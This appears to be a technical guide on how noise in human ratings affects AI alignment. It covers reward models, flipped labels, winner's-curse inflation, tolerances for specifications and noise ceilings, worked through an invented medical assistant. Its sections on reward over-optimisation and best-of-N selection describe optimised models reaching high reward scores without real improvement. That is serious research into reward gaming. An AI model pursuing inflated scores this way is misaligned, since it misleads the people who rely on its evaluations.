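| True share preferring A | True reward difference | Observed share | Learned reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.29 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 79% | 1.31 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 85% | 1.76 |

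Noise in the ratings shrinks the largest reward differences the most. Suppose that 99% of users prefer a response that warns of a fatal drug combination and 60% prefer a friendlier tone. The first difference is about 11 times as large as the second, but the model learns a ratio of only 6. A system trained on these rewards would give up too much safety for a pleasant tone.

People make fewer mistakes on easy pairs. Participants in the kidney study were 99% stable on the uncontroversial ones, so a flip rate of 0.14 would have been far too high there. Correcting an observed share of 90% at that rate would give a true share of 106%. A share above 100% shows that the developer has applied the wrong flip rate to the item.

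*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment with noise in the ratings used to train a reward model. Scores on two standard benchmarks hardly changed when the ratings contained a systematic shift, but fell as the share of random labels rose. They fell less on safety questions than on difficult chat and reasoning questions. The benchmarks test whether a model ranks responses correctly, so the stable scores do not show that the model's own ratings are at the right level.

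### Corrections for flipped labels

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tested several corrections on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula directly to the language model, without a separate reward model. They flipped the labels on 10%, 20% or 30% of 19,852 comparisons at random and trained the model with each method. Another AI model then compared its responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means the two were judged equally good.

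| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Correction for a known flip rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Separate weight for each comparison | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Knowing the exact flip rate recovered only part of the loss. The third method, developed by Luo and colleagues, gives every comparison a weight w between 0 and 1, so that

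probability of the recorded label = w × P + (1 − w) × (1 − P),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. A weight of 1 trusts the label, ½ ignores it and 0 reverses it. The method trusts every label that the model agrees with and reduces the weight of those it strongly contradicts.

The method's impressive win rates do not show that it found the errors. It flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. It also reached a 52.8% win rate when Luo and colleagues had flipped no labels, so part of its advantage comes from something other than finding flipped labels.

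A single label contains too little information to show whether it is wrong. Luo and colleagues prove that, even if the true rewards are known and a label is as likely to be reversed as not, the best possible test errs with probability 1 / (1 + exp(|reward difference|)). For a pair on which users divide 60–40, the error rate is 40%. Methods like theirs may also mistake a minority's sincere preferences for errors. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method for training robots, goes further and reverses the labels that most strongly contradict the model's predictions. A developer whose value target includes disagreement should separate the groups before using either method.

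Simulations by Luo and colleagues also show how correcting for the overall flip rate fails when flips depend on the item. The researchers tied the flips to a feature unrelated to the true preferences. The correction reduced the total error in the learned weights from 0.67 to 0.56, but it did so by making the weights larger without changing their proportions. The angle between the learned and true weights, which measures whether the model has the right trade-offs, therefore stayed at 0.59, compared with 0.15 when the labels were correct.

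### A wrong model of the rater

Every correction relies on a model of how people produce their ratings, and that model will be wrong to some degree. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how much such errors matter when a system infers a reward from people's actions. It measures the error in the human model by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

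Their first result is discouraging. When the possible actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the human can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof relies on a contrived person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence,

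where c measures how sharply the probabilities of people's actions respond to the reward. Roughly, the condition rules out people who become less likely to choose something as its reward rises. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it, but in their experiments, including one with real human data, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

When correcting for flipped ratings, a small error in the assumed flip rate matters little if the ratings are closely split, but a lot if they are lopsided. Suppose the true flip rate is 0.10 and the developer uses 0.14. If 60% of the observed ratings favor one response, the corrected reward difference is 0.57 instead of 0.51. If 85% do, it is 4.26 instead of 2.71. Developers should therefore rerun the correction with several plausible flip rates and distrust large reward differences that depend on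 which rate they choose.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Noise also matters when a developer uses scores to select something. Suppose that the average score is 50, the reliability is 0.6 and one item scores 90. If true values and errors both follow bell curves,

expected true value = average + reliability × (score − average),

which is 50 + 0.6 × 40 = 74. Items with very high scores tend to be both good and lucky, and a second measurement would not repeat the luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and when someone has picked the item for its high score they also call it the winner's curse. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on automatic prompt optimisation, applies the same kind of shrinkage to the measured gains of winning prompts.

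The problem grows as the developer compares more candidates. Suppose the scores in the same example have a standard deviation of 15.

| Candidates compared | Expected score of the winner | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 65 | 59 |
| 16 | 76 | 66 |
| 100 | 88 | 73 |

The true value still rises, so searching is worthwhile, but the score becomes an increasingly poor guide to what the search has achieved.

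Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much selection inflated scores when language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, though individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points.

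A developer who tries many versions of the medical assistant should likewise ask new users to rate the top-rated version. But if the new users also favor long answers, they will overrate it too.

### When more optimisation makes the system worse

Training against a reward model searches for high scores on a much larger scale, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2022 that it can eventually do harm. They used one reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) recounts that when a model was optimised against the smaller reward models, the judging model's score at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, and then fell. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

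The winner's curse alone does not explain the fall, because the true value keeps rising in the table above. In 2024, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso identified heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, as one possible cause. They showed that with such errors, training can reach a very high reward without any real improvement, even under a penalty for moving far from the original model.

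In best-of-N selection, a system writes N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves what happens as N grows if true quality has an upper limit.

| Error in the reward | True quality of the selected response |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | Keeps rising towards the best possible |
| Laplace distribution, with somewhat heavier tails | Rises to a plateau |
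| Heavy-tailed | Eventually returns to that of a random response |
| Bell curve, widest for bad responses | Can fall below that of a random response |

A very high score comes from a very good response or a very large rating error. If errors follow a bell curve, each extra point of error is much less likely than the last, so a good response is the more likely explanation. If errors have heavy tails, an enormous error is hardly less likely than a slightly smaller one, so the score is almost no evidence of a good response. For some heavy-tailed errors, best-of-N is still safer than training with a KL penalty, according to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026).

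The last row of the table matters most for ratings of values, where reliability often differs between items. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough formula for the N at which wrong answers catch up with right ones, if the scores of both follow bell curves and those of wrong answers vary more:

N = exp[(difference in average score)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviation)²)].

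Suppose that right answers score 1 point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Wrong answers catch up at about 7 responses if their standard deviation is 1.5, but only at about 270,000 if it is 1.2. The developer therefore has to know how the noise differs between good and bad responses, not just the average reliability.

Gui and colleagues also looked for the problem in real data, with 13 reward models on five kinds of task and up to 32 responses per prompt. The highest-scoring responses were worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. One reward model's accuracy peaked with two responses to choose from and was 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. Three others reduced accuracy as soon as they had more than one response to choose from. A computer could check the answers in every task, but it can't check value judgments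 that way, so similar failures there would be harder to notice.

Aouad and colleagues ask how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of data. Their theory and experiments suggest that the achievable improvement grows roughly with

√(the smaller of log M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The square root of log M grows by only about 40% as M goes from 600 to 300,000, so extra data justifies only a little more optimisation. The pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels. As in the 2022 study, a reward model stood in for people, and the noise was random and not biased.

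The safest course for the medical assistant is to save several versions during training and have users rate each version's answers. If the reward keeps rising after the users' ratings level off, the developer should go back to an earlier version.

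## Set the width of the tolerance

A noisier estimate of what people want should not give the system a wider tolerance. This is open to dispute, because a developer could base the width on the harm a deviation does, the range of behaviour people say they would accept, or the noise in the data. Harm and acceptance are good reasons to permit or forbid a deviation, whereas noise is a reason to measure again. Until someone does, a noisy estimate usually leaves the system less room. The methods for setting the width come from manufacturing and social psychology, and applying them to an alignment specification is new.

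### The cost of a deviation

If a factory relies on tolerance limits alone, it treats every part within them as equally good. With a limit of 10 points in the medical example, an assistant 9 points off target passes and one 11 points off fails, though users would hardly notice the difference between them. The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi replaced this sudden step with a smooth curve:

loss = k × D²,

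where D is the true difference between the system's behaviour and the value target, and k converts squared points into a cost. If the loss is lowest at the target, the curve is flat there, and any smooth curve of that kind is close to a parabola for small deviations. For large deviations the formula is only a convenient guess.

We can calculate k from the cost of a single deviation. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant 20 points off target costs users an extra $8 per conversation on average, through needless calls to pharmacists if it is too cautious or missed warnings if it is not cautious enough. Then k is 8 / 20², or $0.02 per squared point. Halving the deviation cuts the loss to a quarter, so an assistant 10 points off costs users $2. If the people responsible for the assistant decide that users should bear no more than $2 per conversation, the limit is 10 points either way.

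The cost of a deviation is uncertain too. OIML notes that people who set tolerance limits in fields such as food safety and environmental protection may find it hard to assess the consequences of a wrong decision, and it keeps this difficulty separate from measurement uncertainty. If a 20-point deviation might really cost $16, the $2 limit falls to about 7 points. To settle the cost, the developer would need evidence about what happens to patients, since asking more users how much caution they want would not settle it.

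The survey's uncertainty matters because the developer knows only how far the assistant is from the estimated target. Call that distance d, and call the error in the estimate e, so that D = d + e. If the error averages zero and has a standard deviation of u, then

expected loss = k × average of (d + e)² = k(d² + u²).

The survey of 50 people, with 20 prompts on one occasion, had a u of 3.29 points, so even an assistant exactly on the estimate costs users about $0.22 per conversation. To keep the expected loss within $2, d² + 3.29² must not exceed 10². This limits d to 9.4 points, over half a point less than the 10 that would be allowed without uncertainty. With a u of 8, the limit would be 6 points, and with a u of 10, the survey error alone would account for the whole $2.

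The same formula can be used to estimate how much better measurement is worth. Four separate small surveys would lower u to 1.65 and cut the cost of the survey error from $0.22 to $0.05, saving users about $160,000 over a million conversations. The extra 3,000 ratings would almost certainly cost less than that. OIML recommends comparing the cost of reducing uncertainty with the benefit of knowing the true value better.

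All this assumes that each extra point of deviation costs more than the last. Other loss curves give different results when u is 3.29.

| How the loss grows | Permitted distance from the estimate |
|---|---|
| No harm up to 10 points, then serious harm (the developer wants a 95% chance of avoiding it) | 4.6 |
| With the square of the deviation | 9.4 |
| In proportion to the deviation | 10.0 |
| With the square root of the deviation | 10.3 |

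Noise can therefore justify a slightly wider tolerance if the harm from deviation levels off. Harm could level off near the top of the caution scale, where the assistant is already declining to answer and a few more points change little. That assumption is hard to defend close to the target, where the first few points of deviation should matter least.

### What people would accept

Social judgment theory, which Muzafer Sherif, Carl Hovland and others developed around 1960, treats an attitude as a range of positions. In a typical study, participants read statements that run from one extreme to the other. They mark the statement they agree with most, then any others they find acceptable, and then those they reject. The acceptable statements make up a person's latitude of acceptance. People who care strongly about an issue tend to accept fewer positions and reject more.

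A developer could adapt this method by writing answers to the painkiller question at different levels of caution and asking users which ones they would accept. Suppose users' preferred levels follow a bell curve centered on 60, with a standard deviation of 12 to match the lasting differences between people in the pilot. Suppose also that everyone accepts answers up to 15 points from their own level.

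| Assistant's distance from the average | Users who accept its level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 15 | 49% |
| 20 | 34% |

Nearly two-thirds of users would accept an assistant 10 points from the average, but less than a majority would accept one 15 points away. Acceptance changes fairly little near the average, so requiring a deviation below 5 points would satisfy few additional people.

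Users sometimes accept answers that are bad for them. For example, someone who doesn't know that too much paracetamol damages the liver may accept an answer that leaves this out. User acceptance is therefore a good reason to make a tolerance narrower than the harm alone would require, but not to make it wider.

A careless participant who ticks every answer appears to have unlimited latitude. The developer can check for such participants by including an answer that no attentive user should accept, such as one that calls any dose safe.

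The developer also can't infer from people's inconsistency how much latitude to allow. As in the kidney experiments, someone who wavers may be indifferent or may find the choice hard. To find out which, the developer has to ask users separately what they would accept.

### The argument for widening

The argument for a wider tolerance is based on fairness. With an estimate of 60 and a u of 3.29, the 95% range for the value target runs from about 54 to 66. An assistant at 65 may be giving users exactly what they want, and a tester who faults it is claiming more than the data show. On this view, the tolerance should be at least as wide as the 95% range and grow with it.

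A rule like that rewards poor measurement. The next table uses the pilot's variance components to compare a tolerance equal to the 95% range with the distance that keeps the expected loss within $2.

| Survey | Ratings | u | Tolerance that follows the noise | Distance that limits the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate surveys of 50 people and 20 prompts | 4,000 | 1.65 | ±3.2 | ±9.9 |
| 50 people, 20 prompts, one occasion | 1,000 | 3.29 | ±6.4 | ±9.4 |
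| 10 people, 5 prompts, one occasion | 50 | 6.25 | ±12.3 | ±7.8 |
| 5 people, 2 prompts, one occasion | 10 | 9.78 | ±19.2 | ±2.1 |

A developer who asked five people two questions would get 38 points of tolerance on a 100-point scale. This can do damage even if nobody cheats, because a failing assistant would pass without improving if its team lost its survey budget.

The argument also rests on a confusion between what a specification permits and what a tester can detect. If a speed camera has an error of 3 km/h, that may be a reason to fine only drivers who are clearly over the limit, but it does not raise the limit. Similarly, fairness to the developer should be addressed through the acceptance limits, which determine what measured behaviour counts as a failure.

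A tolerance that depends on measurement noise also changes when only the noise changes. An assistant at 65 would comply after the 50-person survey. If four separate surveys again put the average at 60, the tolerance would narrow and the same assistant would violate its specification, although neither its behaviour nor users' wishes had changed.

The confusion is easier to see with rare but serious harms. If an assistant gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 random tests, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 0.3%. That would mean 3,000 dangerous answers in a million conversations, and no sensible developer would permit that rate just because the test was too small to rule it out.

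The argument is right that a developer cannot enforce a tolerance finer than the noise. Suppose the specification allowed a deviation of only 2 points. Even if the assistant's true level were exactly 60, the chance that it was within 2 points of what users want would be about 46%, so no test of the assistant could show that it complied. If the consequences call for ±2, the developer needs a better survey. Until then, the honest course is to state ±2 as an aim that nobody can yet verify. Widening the tolerance to ±7 would make the specification testable, but it would also permit harm that the developer has already judged unacceptable.

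### Why one system should vary less than people do

An assistant 20 points off target would repeat the same deviation in every conversation. Single ratings in the pilot had a standard deviation of about 22 points, but that spread describes many people, each with their own deviation, so it doesn't by itself justify letting the assistant be 20 points off.

Suppose that pharmacists' levels of caution also differ from the target, with a standard deviation of 10 points and no shared tendency. If a customer consulted 25 pharmacists, their deviations would mostly cancel, and their average would typically be off by about 2 points. A user who asks 25 questions of an assistant that is 10 points too cautious gets answers that are off by 10 points on average. Real pharmacists share training and professional rules, so their deviations cancel only partly. With a correlation of 0.2 between any two of them,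 the customer's average would typically be off by nearly 5 points.

Some harms do not cancel out. If one pharmacist leaves out a vital warning, an excessive warning from the next does not undo the damage. Under Taguchi's formula, the pharmacists and the assistant cause the same average loss per conversation, since the squared deviation averages 100 in both cases. The assistant does more harm where effects build up, for instance when a user sees so many warnings that they stop reading them, or when thousands of users ring the same clinics. A customer who doubts one pharmacist can also ask another, but a second copy of the assistant will probably err in the same direction. Anthropic writes in the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude that copies of a model share the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound.

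Differences between users do have a cost, but a wider tolerance does nothing to reduce it. If users' preferred levels have a variance of 150 and the assistant treats everyone alike, then

average loss = k(D² + 150).

The 150 costs users $3 per conversation whatever level the developer sets. Personalisation could reduce that cost, but the tolerance limits only the extra loss from D.

The assistant's answers also vary. An average of 60 could come from equal numbers of answers at 20 and 100, which would suit almost nobody. If the answers scatter around the right level for each question with a standard deviation of s, the expected loss becomes k(d² + u² + s²). With an s of 8 and a u of 3.29, the $2 limit leaves only 5 points for d. A developer can deduct the scatter from the tolerance, as here, or limit it separately. A separate limit is easier to test, and engineers can see from it whether they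 have to move the average or make the answers more consistent.

### One-sided limits and unequal costs

Some requirements need only one limit. In an example from OIML, a soft drink container has to withstand a pressure of at least 490 kilopascals, with no upper limit. Other requirements have a second limit that can go unstated. A food preservative that must be at least 99% pure, for example, cannot be more than 100% pure. A specification could similarly require warnings in at least 99% of answers about dangerous drug combinations.

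A one-sided limit is safe only if deviations in the unrestricted direction do little harm or another requirement prevents them. If the medical specification said only that caution must be at least 50, an assistant that refused every question would satisfy it.

Too much caution and too little can both do harm, but their costs may differ. Suppose too little caution costs four times as much as an equal amount of excess caution. The $2 limit still allows the assistant to be 10 points too cautious, but only 5 points not cautious enough. If users want 60, the permitted range is 55 to 70.

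When mistakes in one direction cause a larger loss than mistakes in the other, noise also changes where the developer should aim. An assistant set exactly at the estimate is as likely to fall below the true target as above it, and falling below causes the larger loss. The expected loss is lowest at a level of about 61.8 with a u of 3.29, and at about 63.4 with a u of 6.25. The noisier the survey, the further the developer should lean towards the mistake with the smaller loss, but the permitted range of true differences stays the same.

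### Separate tolerances for groups

An assistant can meet a specification based on average preferences and still fail a minority of users. If a fifth of users have a long-term illness and want a caution level of 72 on average, while the others want 57, the overall average is still 60. An assistant at 52 is within 10 points of that average, but 20 points below what the ill users want on average.

The developer can instead apply ±10 to each group. The permitted ranges are 62 to 82 for users with a long-term illness and 47 to 67 for the rest, so any single level from 62 to 67 satisfies both. If the groups' averages were more than 20 points apart, which is the full width of the tolerance, no single level would satisfy both. Either the assistant would have to adapt to the user, or the developer would have to decide whose wishes take priority.

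The groups should have different widths only if the same deviation harms them differently. A missing warning could be more dangerous for people who take six medicines, which would justify a stricter lower limit for that group.

Setting the tolerance in proportion to the noise would give the opposite result. In a random sample of 50 users, about 10 would have a long-term illness. If the variance components are the same in both groups, u is about 5.1 for those 10 and 3.4 for the other 40. The tolerance would then be about ±10 for the ill users and ±7 for everyone else, so the assistant could deviate furthest from the wishes of the people the developer had heard from least. Recruiting more ill users would cost little and would remove most of the difference.

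### How published specifications leave room

Developers already give their models latitude, but they describe it in words. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) handles conflicts between its goals through a chain of command. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists the levels of that chain, in order, as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, most of the document consists of guidelines that users and developers can override.

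A default of this kind specifies who may change the behaviour, but not how far the behaviour may stray when nobody has changed it. If the default was to add a brief warning to medical answers, a user could ask for no warnings, but a tester would still not know how many missing or overlong warnings to tolerate. OpenAI's models still fall short of the Model Spec, so the size of an acceptable shortfall matters in practice.

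OpenAI's public-input exercise did not establish how wide the tolerance should be. Participants and the model ranked responses in the same order 80% of the time, but a ranking does not show how far apart the responses are. A developer therefore cannot convert the remaining 20% into a permitted range of behaviour.

Anthropic's constitution relies more on the model's judgment. It has a short list of hard constraints that no instruction can lift, along with defaults that businesses and users can adjust. For most other situations, it explains the considerations and leaves Claude to weigh them, on the grounds that rigid rules can work badly in cases their writers did not foresee. This deliberately gives the model wide latitude, but it leaves testers little to measure against.

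Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models is stricter. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that it contains red lines that neither users nor operators can override, including a ban on helping with cyberattacks. Models must also stay within the bounds operators request and must not expand their goals. Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public comment in September 2026 and plans to use a revised version to guide model development from 2027. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), the draft would require models to treat any violation of the code as a failure. That amounts to a tolerance of zero for conduct that either happens or does not. No finite test can prove that a model meets that tolerance, but it still makes clear what the model must not do.

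None of these three specifications appears to state a numerical tolerance for a graded behaviour. That is reasonable for much of their content, since nobody has a good scale for tact or wisdom and a number would only look precise. Caution, response length and refusal frequency are easier to measure, but without a stated range for them, two competent testers can agree on how an assistant behaves and still disagree about whether it complies.

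A numerical tolerance would fit into documents like these without replacing their other parts. The medical specification could have a firm rule to warn about dangerous combinations, a default level of caution with a permitted range, and a description of good judgment for everything else.

### The tolerance in the medical example

The requirement for the invented assistant can now read: "On borderline medical questions, the assistant's average caution must be within 10 points, in either direction, of the average level that its users want." The full width T is therefore 20 points. The limit is based on the $2 loss and on the share of users, nearly two-thirds, who would still accept the assistant's level at the edge of the range. It is the same in both directions because the separate rule on dangerous combinations covers the most expensive errors, and the developer judges the rest to be about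 equally costly.

The limit is 10 points, not 9.4, because it applies to the true difference from what users want. The survey's uncertainty is accounted for when the assistant is tested, so deducting it from the tolerance too would count it twice. The developer should also record the reasons for the limit before seeing any test results. New evidence about harm to patients or about what users accept would then justify changing the limit, but a noisier survey would not.

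## Find the highest agreement score the data allow

An assistant can have the right average level of caution and still be cautious about the wrong questions. If it hedges about sleep and is casual about drug interactions, its average may still be within 10 points of the target. A developer might therefore also require a correlation of at least 0.85, across questions, between the assistant's caution and the caution users want.

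Even a perfect assistant might fail this requirement, because the tester can compare it only with noisy ratings. Other requirements are too easy to pass. If users want no warning on 90% of questions, an assistant that never warns anyone agrees with them 90% of the time. Before choosing a pass mark, the developer should work out what a perfect system would score (the noise ceiling) and what a useless one would score. Noise ceilings are familiar in psychology and neuroscience, but using one to set a pass mark in an AI specification is new.

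### The ceiling for a correlation

As before, let V be the variance of the true values and E the variance of the errors, here those in the average ratings. A perfect system's scores equal the true values, so their covariance with the ratings is V. Therefore

highest correlation = V / √(V × (V + E)) = √(V / (V + E)) = √reliability.

An imperfect system's expected score is its correlation with the true values multiplied by this ceiling.

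Averaging over k raters with unrelated errors divides the error variance by k. If one rating has reliability ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With a single-rating reliability of 0.25 and five raters, the reliability of the average rating is 1.25 / 2 = 0.625. The ceiling is the square root of that, about 0.79, so a perfect assistant would usually fail a requirement of 0.85.

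| Raters per question | Reliability of the average | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 13 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

A reliability as low as 0.25 is realistic. The variance components from the medical pilot give a reliability of 60 / (60 + 120 + 136), or 0.19, if the same users rate every question.

The pass mark should also be some way below the ceiling. On 100 questions with five raters each, a perfect assistant would typically score between 0.70 and 0.85, so a pass mark of 0.79 would fail it about half the time. A more workable requirement is a correlation of 0.80 with the average of 13 users' ratings. A perfect assistant would almost always pass, while one whose caution was unrelated to users' wishes would score about zero.

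The ceiling for a system's agreement with a person is higher than the agreement between two people, because a perfect system adds no noise of its own. If two raters each have a reliability of 0.25, they correlate at 0.25 with each other, but a perfect system correlates at 0.50 with either of them. A system can therefore agree with people more than they agree with one another and still be far from perfect.

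### A worked case from street safety

In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated a ceiling on the agreement score of a system that predicts from photographs how safe a street feels to pedestrians. In 70 sessions, participants gave 3,669 ratings of 494 photographs on a scale from 1 to 5. Two people who rated the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average.

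To estimate the reliability, the researchers randomly split each image's raters into two halves, averaged each half and correlated the two sets of averages. Over 2,000 random splits, the mean correlation was 0.356. That is the reliability of half the raters, so they used the Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 to get 0.525 for all of them. They report a ceiling of 0.737. (The square root of 0.525 is actually 0.725, but the difference hardly matters here.)

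The system's predictions had a correlation of 0.262 with the average ratings, which is 35% of the ceiling. Rater noise therefore explains why the score could not be close to 1, but not why it was as low as 0.26. Using single ratings instead of averages lowers the correlation to 0.125 and the ceiling to 0.366, so the system still reaches about a third of the ceiling. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the system explains only about 12% of the variance that a perfect system could.

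Parkinson and colleagues also tried a version that had scored 44% higher on a benchmark, but it did no better on the local streets (0.250). They suspect that the training data, only 49 images from elsewhere, limit the system's performance. That seems more plausible than rater noise, since both versions scored far below the ceiling.

### Scoring predictions against individuals

A ceiling based on average ratings treats all disagreement as error. If the value target includes people's different views, the developer has to compare the system with individual raters, after removing as much of each rater's own inconsistency as possible. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to do this for classifiers.

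Their main example is a dataset of 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit. Between 4 and 10 annotators judged whether each comment was toxic. Developers usually treat the majority's label as correct. Gordon and colleagues instead treat each person's stable opinion, the label they would give most often if asked repeatedly, as correct for that person. The method has four steps.

1. Estimate the probability p that people depart from their stable opinion, using the share r of repeated labels that differ: p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2. The dataset contains about 100,000 repeated labels, which the researchers grouped by how the annotators had split. Where 55–60% had called a comment toxic, r was 0.291, which makes p 0.176.
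2. Correct each comment's split for this noise. With the correction for flipped choices, an observed split of 60–40 becomes about 65–35.
3. Draw ten labels at random from the corrected split, as if ten people had given their stable opinions.
4. Compare the classifier's single prediction with each of the ten labels.

On a comment with a 65–35 split, no single decision can satisfy more than 65% of people.

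Toxicity classifiers are usually scored by ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best published model scored 0.95 against majority labels. Even a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority's label scored only 0.73 against individuals' estimated stable opinions. A real model that the researchers tested fell from 0.973 against majority labels to 0.726 against those opinions.

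The loss depends on how much people disagree on the task. Always predicting the majority's label gave 62.6% accuracy for rating the credibility of articles, but 99.7% for deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses.

A model that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic could score above 0.73, the figure Gordon and colleagues present as the maximum. Their hypothetical classifier answers only yes or no, while ROC AUC rewards finer rankings. Accuracy is a safer measure when the system has to make a yes-or-no decision.

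The correction is also imperfect. The researchers checked it on 2,662 cases in which an annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times, using the annotator's most common answer as the stable opinion. The correction moved the accuracy score only 27% of the way towards the score based on those opinions. For datasets without repeated labels, the researchers estimate p from patterns across annotators. On the toxicity data, this method gave a ceiling of 0.81 instead of 0.73.

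*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, cites the 2021 method for its use of annotators' consistency and describes a wider move towards measuring errors for each annotator or comparing whole distributions of labels. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026), 15 algorithms predicted individual ratings in 46 datasets and did worse for people who often disagreed with others. A good average score can therefore hide a poor fit to minorities. But some frequent dissenters may have answered carelessly, which would lower the highest score a model could reach for them.

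### Dividing by people's own consistency

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used repeated answers as a yardstick. They interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had a language model predict each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered the survey again two weeks later, which allowed the researchers to calculate

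normalised accuracy = the model's accuracy / the person's agreement with their own earlier answers.

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% figure the study became known for is a normalised score, not the share of answers the model got right. The current version of the study uses a newer model and reports the raw figures first. Given both interviews and other survey answers, the model predicted 72.8% of answers correctly, while people repeated 79.5% of their own. The normalised accuracy is 0.92.

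Giving everyone the most common answer to each question is right 59.3% of the time. That is about 75% of the rate at which people repeat their own answers, which gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.75. A specification that required a normalised accuracy of 0.70 would therefore pass a system that used no information about the individual.

The highest possible agreement score can exceed people's own consistency, because consistency compares two answers that both contain noise. If every question had two options and the same flip rate, a consistency of 79.5% would mean that people depart from their stable answer 11.6% of the time. A system that always predicted the stable answer would then match 88.4% of people's responses, and a score of 72.8% would be only 82% of that maximum. These figures are rough, because many of the survey's questions have more than two options.

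The method of division can matter even more. For personality traits, the model's predictions correlated with people's scores at 0.86 on average, and people's own retest correlation was 0.95. Dividing 0.86 by 0.95 gives 0.91, but the published normalised score is 1.00, probably because the researchers divided person by person before averaging, so participants with very inconsistent answers had small divisors and inflated the result. Spearman's correction, which divides by the square root of the reliabilities of both sets of scores, gives 0.88.

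### Comparing a model with one human rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test avoids calculating a ceiling, and it needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

The tester sets one annotator aside and uses the others as the reference, then checks for each item whether the model or the excluded annotator is closer to the reference, counting ties for both. The model beats that annotator if a statistical test shows that the annotator's advantage is smaller than a margin ε, which allows for the model's lower cost. With an ε of 0.1, for example, the model can be closer slightly less often and still win. The tester repeats this for every annotator, corrects for the number of tests, and accepts the model if it beats at least half of them. At least one of the six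 models that Calderon and colleagues tried passed on nine of their ten datasets.

The comparison is fair because the model and the excluded annotator are scored against the same noisy reference. But the less reliable the annotators are, the easier the test is to pass. An annotator with a reliability of 0.25 correlates only 0.50 with the true values, so a model could match that annotator and still be a poor guide to what users want. The test is more useful for deciding whether an AI grader can replace a human one than whether an assistant meets its specification.

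### How a high score can mislead

The ceiling is also an estimate. If the single-rating reliability in the medical example could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35, the ceiling for five raters could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.85. An assistant that scored 0.70 would then be between 82% and 102% of the ceiling.

Dividing by a low ceiling magnifies every error in the score. Suppose the average ratings have a reliability of 0.10, which puts the ceiling at 0.32, and the assistant scores 0.30 on 100 questions. The assistant seems to have reached 95% of the ceiling, but sampling error alone gives a range from 35% to 148%. Developers should report the raw score, the ceiling and the uncertainty of both. If the ceiling is very low, they should collect more ratings before drawing any conclusion from the ratio.

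Raters can also share a bias, and splitting them into halves does not reveal it. Suppose 60% of the variance in average ratings comes from how good the answers are and 40% from an unrelated preference for long answers, and there are enough raters to remove random error. The two halves agree perfectly, so the estimated ceiling is 1. An AI grader that matches the raters, including their preference for length, scores 1.00, while one that judges quality perfectly scores √0.6, or 0.77. A specification that required 0.90 would reject the better grader.

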